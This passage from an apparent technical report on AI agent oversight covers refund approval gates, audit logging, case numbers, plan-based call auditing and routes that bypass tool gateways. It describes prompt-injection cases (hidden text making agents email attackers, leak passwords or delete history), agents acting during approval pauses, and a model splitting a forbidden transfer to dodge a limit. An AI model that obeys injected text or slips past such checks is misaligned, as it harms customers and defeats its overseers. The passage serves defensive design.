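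It is unclear how often this happens in practice. On ten tasks written to make the fault possible, GPT-4o put the sensitive call in the same turn as another call in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. When Khan had models use unmodified toolkits, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. But on more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear.

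LangGraph's second fault is that it reruns the paused step from the beginning after an approval, so anything the step did before the pause happens twice. If a step issued one customer's refund and then paused for approval of another's, the first customer could be refunded twice. An approval that works only once prevents this. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, has the same safeguard and uses up each approval before the tool runs.

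Khan also built an external gate that every action must pass before it takes effect. It stopped all the violations found in the tests, added about a millisecond to each change, and blocked no legitimate changes in simulated retail tasks. Those results hold only if every action goes through the gate.

### What to log and where

The scaffold should write its log entry after every hook has run, immediately before it sends a call to the server. At that point, it can record the arguments it is sending and the connection it is using, alongside the arguments the model wrote.

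No single program sees everything, however. A blocked refund never reaches the shop server, so only the scaffold or gateway can record the attempt. The manager's decision happens on another screen, so the approval service has to record that. For a refund that the agent first tried to issue without approval, a full record would look like this:

| No. | Event | Recorded by | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
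| 1 | Refund blocked | Gateway | Order 4417, €38, no approval number |
| 2 | Approval requested | Approval service | Order 4417, €38, "item arrived broken" |
| 3 | Approval given | Approval service | Manager's name, time, €38, `apr_902` |
| 4 | Refund started | Gateway | Arguments as written and as sent |
| 5 | Refund finished | Gateway | Payment reference |

*Auditable Agents* requires a record to show each action, its context, the policy verdict, the component responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Row 1 should be kept because it provides context. In the paper's example, a policy check blocks an agent's first version of an email, a person approves the second, and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell an ordinary run from an attempt to get around the check.

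One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log holds. Suppose a retailer requires a manager to approve the exact amount of each refund, but its log records only "approved: yes". An auditor who finds a €43 refund can't tell whether the manager approved that amount. *Auditable Agents* treats "undecidable" as a third verdict alongside compliance and violation. The retailer should therefore design its log by working out which fields are needed to check each rule.

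Logging both before and after the call also makes crashes visible. If the scaffold fails during a payment, the log contains a start without a finish, and someone can check with the payment service. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, argues that agent frameworks tend to scatter logging and permission checks across individual tools, where developers apply them inconsistently. Yu proposes wrapping tools in shared code that writes records before and after each call and on error, as `run_tool` does.

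The log also needs protection from later changes. *Auditable Agents* ranks four levels of protection from weakest to strongest: none, a log that accepts only additions, a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, and signed entries that an outsider can verify. Chained entries are useful to the retailer because editing one breaks every link after it. But if the log stored only a fingerprint of the arguments, an auditor could use it to confirm that a copy was genuine, not to read the amount. Keeping the arguments themselves means keeping customers' details, and the paper leaves open how to reconcile full records with privacy law.

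Checking and logging each call adds little delay. Aegis, a gate that checks calls and writes signed records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These results come from the developers' own tests on a small sample, so the speed measurement is more convincing than the detection rate.

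### A case number on every tool call

Complete logs can still be useless to an auditor who can't connect them to a decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system in which agents check the identity of people applying for a US consumer credit product. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the actual reasons, so an auditor must be able to trace the outcome of an individual application to the documents and policy checks behind it.

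At first, the auditors couldn't reliably pick out the tool calls that belonged to a particular applicant. The system logged its calls well enough for developers to debug it, but the entries didn't include the case number.

The team then required every tool call to carry the case number as a header and logged each response under that number. The coordinating agent's log and the record of the decision included the same number, so internal auditors could link the three records and rebuild the full chain of calls for any case from its number alone.

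The change was expensive because developers hadn't built the tools to accept a case number, so they had to alter the interface of every existing tool, then test and validate each one again. Guda and colleagues don't say how many hours or how much money this took, and the company's records are confidential, so this is one team's account of its own system. Their advice to settle on the identifier before building any tools still seems sound.

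A retailer whose tools are already built can instead avoid changing them by having its gateway attach a case number only to its own log entries. The shop's and the payment service's records would still lack the number, so an auditor would have to match them by order, amount and time. With either design, the scaffold should assign the number, because a model that had to copy it into each call could copy the wrong one.

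Guda and colleagues also propose checking the record before a decision takes effect. If the numbered events have a gap or required evidence is missing, the case goes to a person. They prove that a case passes only if its record satisfies their rules, assuming that every tool call goes through the gate and that the log and the individual checks are sound. The retailer could run a similar check before the agent's loop ends. This would catch a missing entry while the conversation was still open, although the customer would already have the money.

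### Checking calls against a plan

Fixed rules cover only the actions their writers anticipated. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tests a more flexible method, designed to stop prompt injection. Before the agent reads any tool results, a model sees the agent's instructions, the user's request and the tool catalogue, and writes a plan. The plan lists the tools the task should need, any argument values the request determines, and any order the calls must follow. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan in a few millionths of a second.

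In one example, a user asks who else is coming to an event. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker, and the agent tries to do so. The code blocks the `send_email` call because the plan contains only calendar and contact lookups.

Shavit replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a benchmark called AgentDojo. The results cover 76 tasks that played no part in the design:

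| What the code checks | Attacks that reach a harmful step | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with lookups of the user's own data exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The paper's headline attack success rate for the full audit is 3.3%, because it counts an attack as successful if its first call gets through, even if that call is only a lookup. By either measure, the audit stops most attacks but flags two in five harmless tasks. When a second model reviewed the calls flagged by the version of the audit that exempts lookups and ignores order, it cleared a quarter of the harmless calls and none of the harmful ones. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

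These figures come from replays in which a blocked agent is assumed to give up instead of trying another route. They also come from an old model. In a small live trial, the newer GPT-5.2 ignored the hidden instructions in all 20 runs, so there were no successful attacks for the audit to prevent. A simpler defence built into AgentDojo, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, cut successful attacks to 6.5% without reducing the share of harmless tasks the agent completed. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from a shorter tool list.

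The method checks only the calls an agent makes, so an agent that never calls `log_action` triggers no alarm. And if the planning model leaves `log_action` out of its plan, the code will block the agent's attempt to write a log entry. The plans lacked a needed tool in at least 15% of harmless tasks, so this could happen fairly often. The retailer should write the rules for its oversight tools by hand and leave only the others to the planner. Ordering rules inferred by the planning model accounted for 26 of the 35 false alarms during development. A fixed rule that `issue_refund` must follow `request_approval` should cause fewer.

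### Actions that bypass the gateway

An agent that can run shell commands could use one to contact a payment service directly, and a gateway for tool calls would record only that the agent had run a command. *Kairos* (2026) notes that monitors at the point where a scaffold sends out tool calls detect only the actions an agent declares, and instead places its monitor at the boundary between the agent's environment and everything outside. Tools can also do things their descriptions omit. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only writing a file but whose code also sends usage data elsewhere.

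*AgentBouncer* (2026) handles hidden actions by checking the requests that a running tool makes to the operating system. It can block one request without stopping the rest of the tool's work. A language model decides the cases that no fixed rule covers, and the software reuses those decisions for the rest of the run. Reusing them saves time, but Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered check.

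Covering every route is hard even for someone who sets out to do it. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a tool gateway built into an operating system, first claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths from an agent to the system. The paper withdrew that claim after a later count on a running machine found 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated. The paths for MCP tools were all covered, but six lower-level ones remained open.

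The retailer has an easier problem because it mainly needs to control one action, issuing refunds. If only the shop server holds the password for the payment service, a shell command or a vendor's tool can't issue a refund. The retailer would then have to check one program instead of every path out of the agent's computer.

### Reasons, concerns and requests for help

Automatic logging records what an agent did but not why. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which hidden text in a bug report leads a coding agent to leak passwords and delete a project's history, while the logs contain only a series of legitimate-looking tool calls. Yu wants audit trails to include the agent's reasons, but the sample entry written before a call contains only the time, session, function name and stage. The retailer can make `reason` a required argument of `issue_refund`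 so that the model has to write something, but no schema can check that it is true.

Some oversight can't be automatic because no particular call should trigger it. Suppose the customer mentions that the mug cracked when they poured in hot tea, burning their hand. Someone at the retailer should hear about a dangerous product. A hook on `issue_refund` would receive an order number and €38, the same as for a mug that broke in the post. Only the model has read the message, so only the model can decide to report it. The same is true when an agent is unsure how to apply a policy and should ask. Tools for raising a concern or asking for help therefore have to stay in the model's list, and the model may fail to call them, a risk the retailer has removed from logging.

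### The burden on the people who approve

A gate can confirm that a manager approved a refund but not that the manager thought about it. *Agenra* explicitly relies on the reviewer's judgement, and Adam and colleagues warn that repeated permission prompts lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. If the retailer issues 300 refunds a day and each approval takes two minutes, the approvals take ten hours of a manager's time, and few managers would read the last request as carefully as the first.

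Slow approvals can do harm too. In the credit system that Guda and colleagues describe, a person had to approve each new version of the company's policies before the agents could use it. When the company dropped an identity check for some applicants, the agents kept requiring it until someone approved the new document. Internal audit, not the system's own monitoring, discovered the problem.

The obvious way to reduce the number of approval requests is to require approval only above a threshold. If 5% of refunds exceed €100, the manager reviews 15 requests a day instead of 300. The check then has to add up all the refunds on an order, because an agent could otherwise stay under the limit by splitting a €190 refund into two of €95, much as a model split a forbidden transfer in the experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley.
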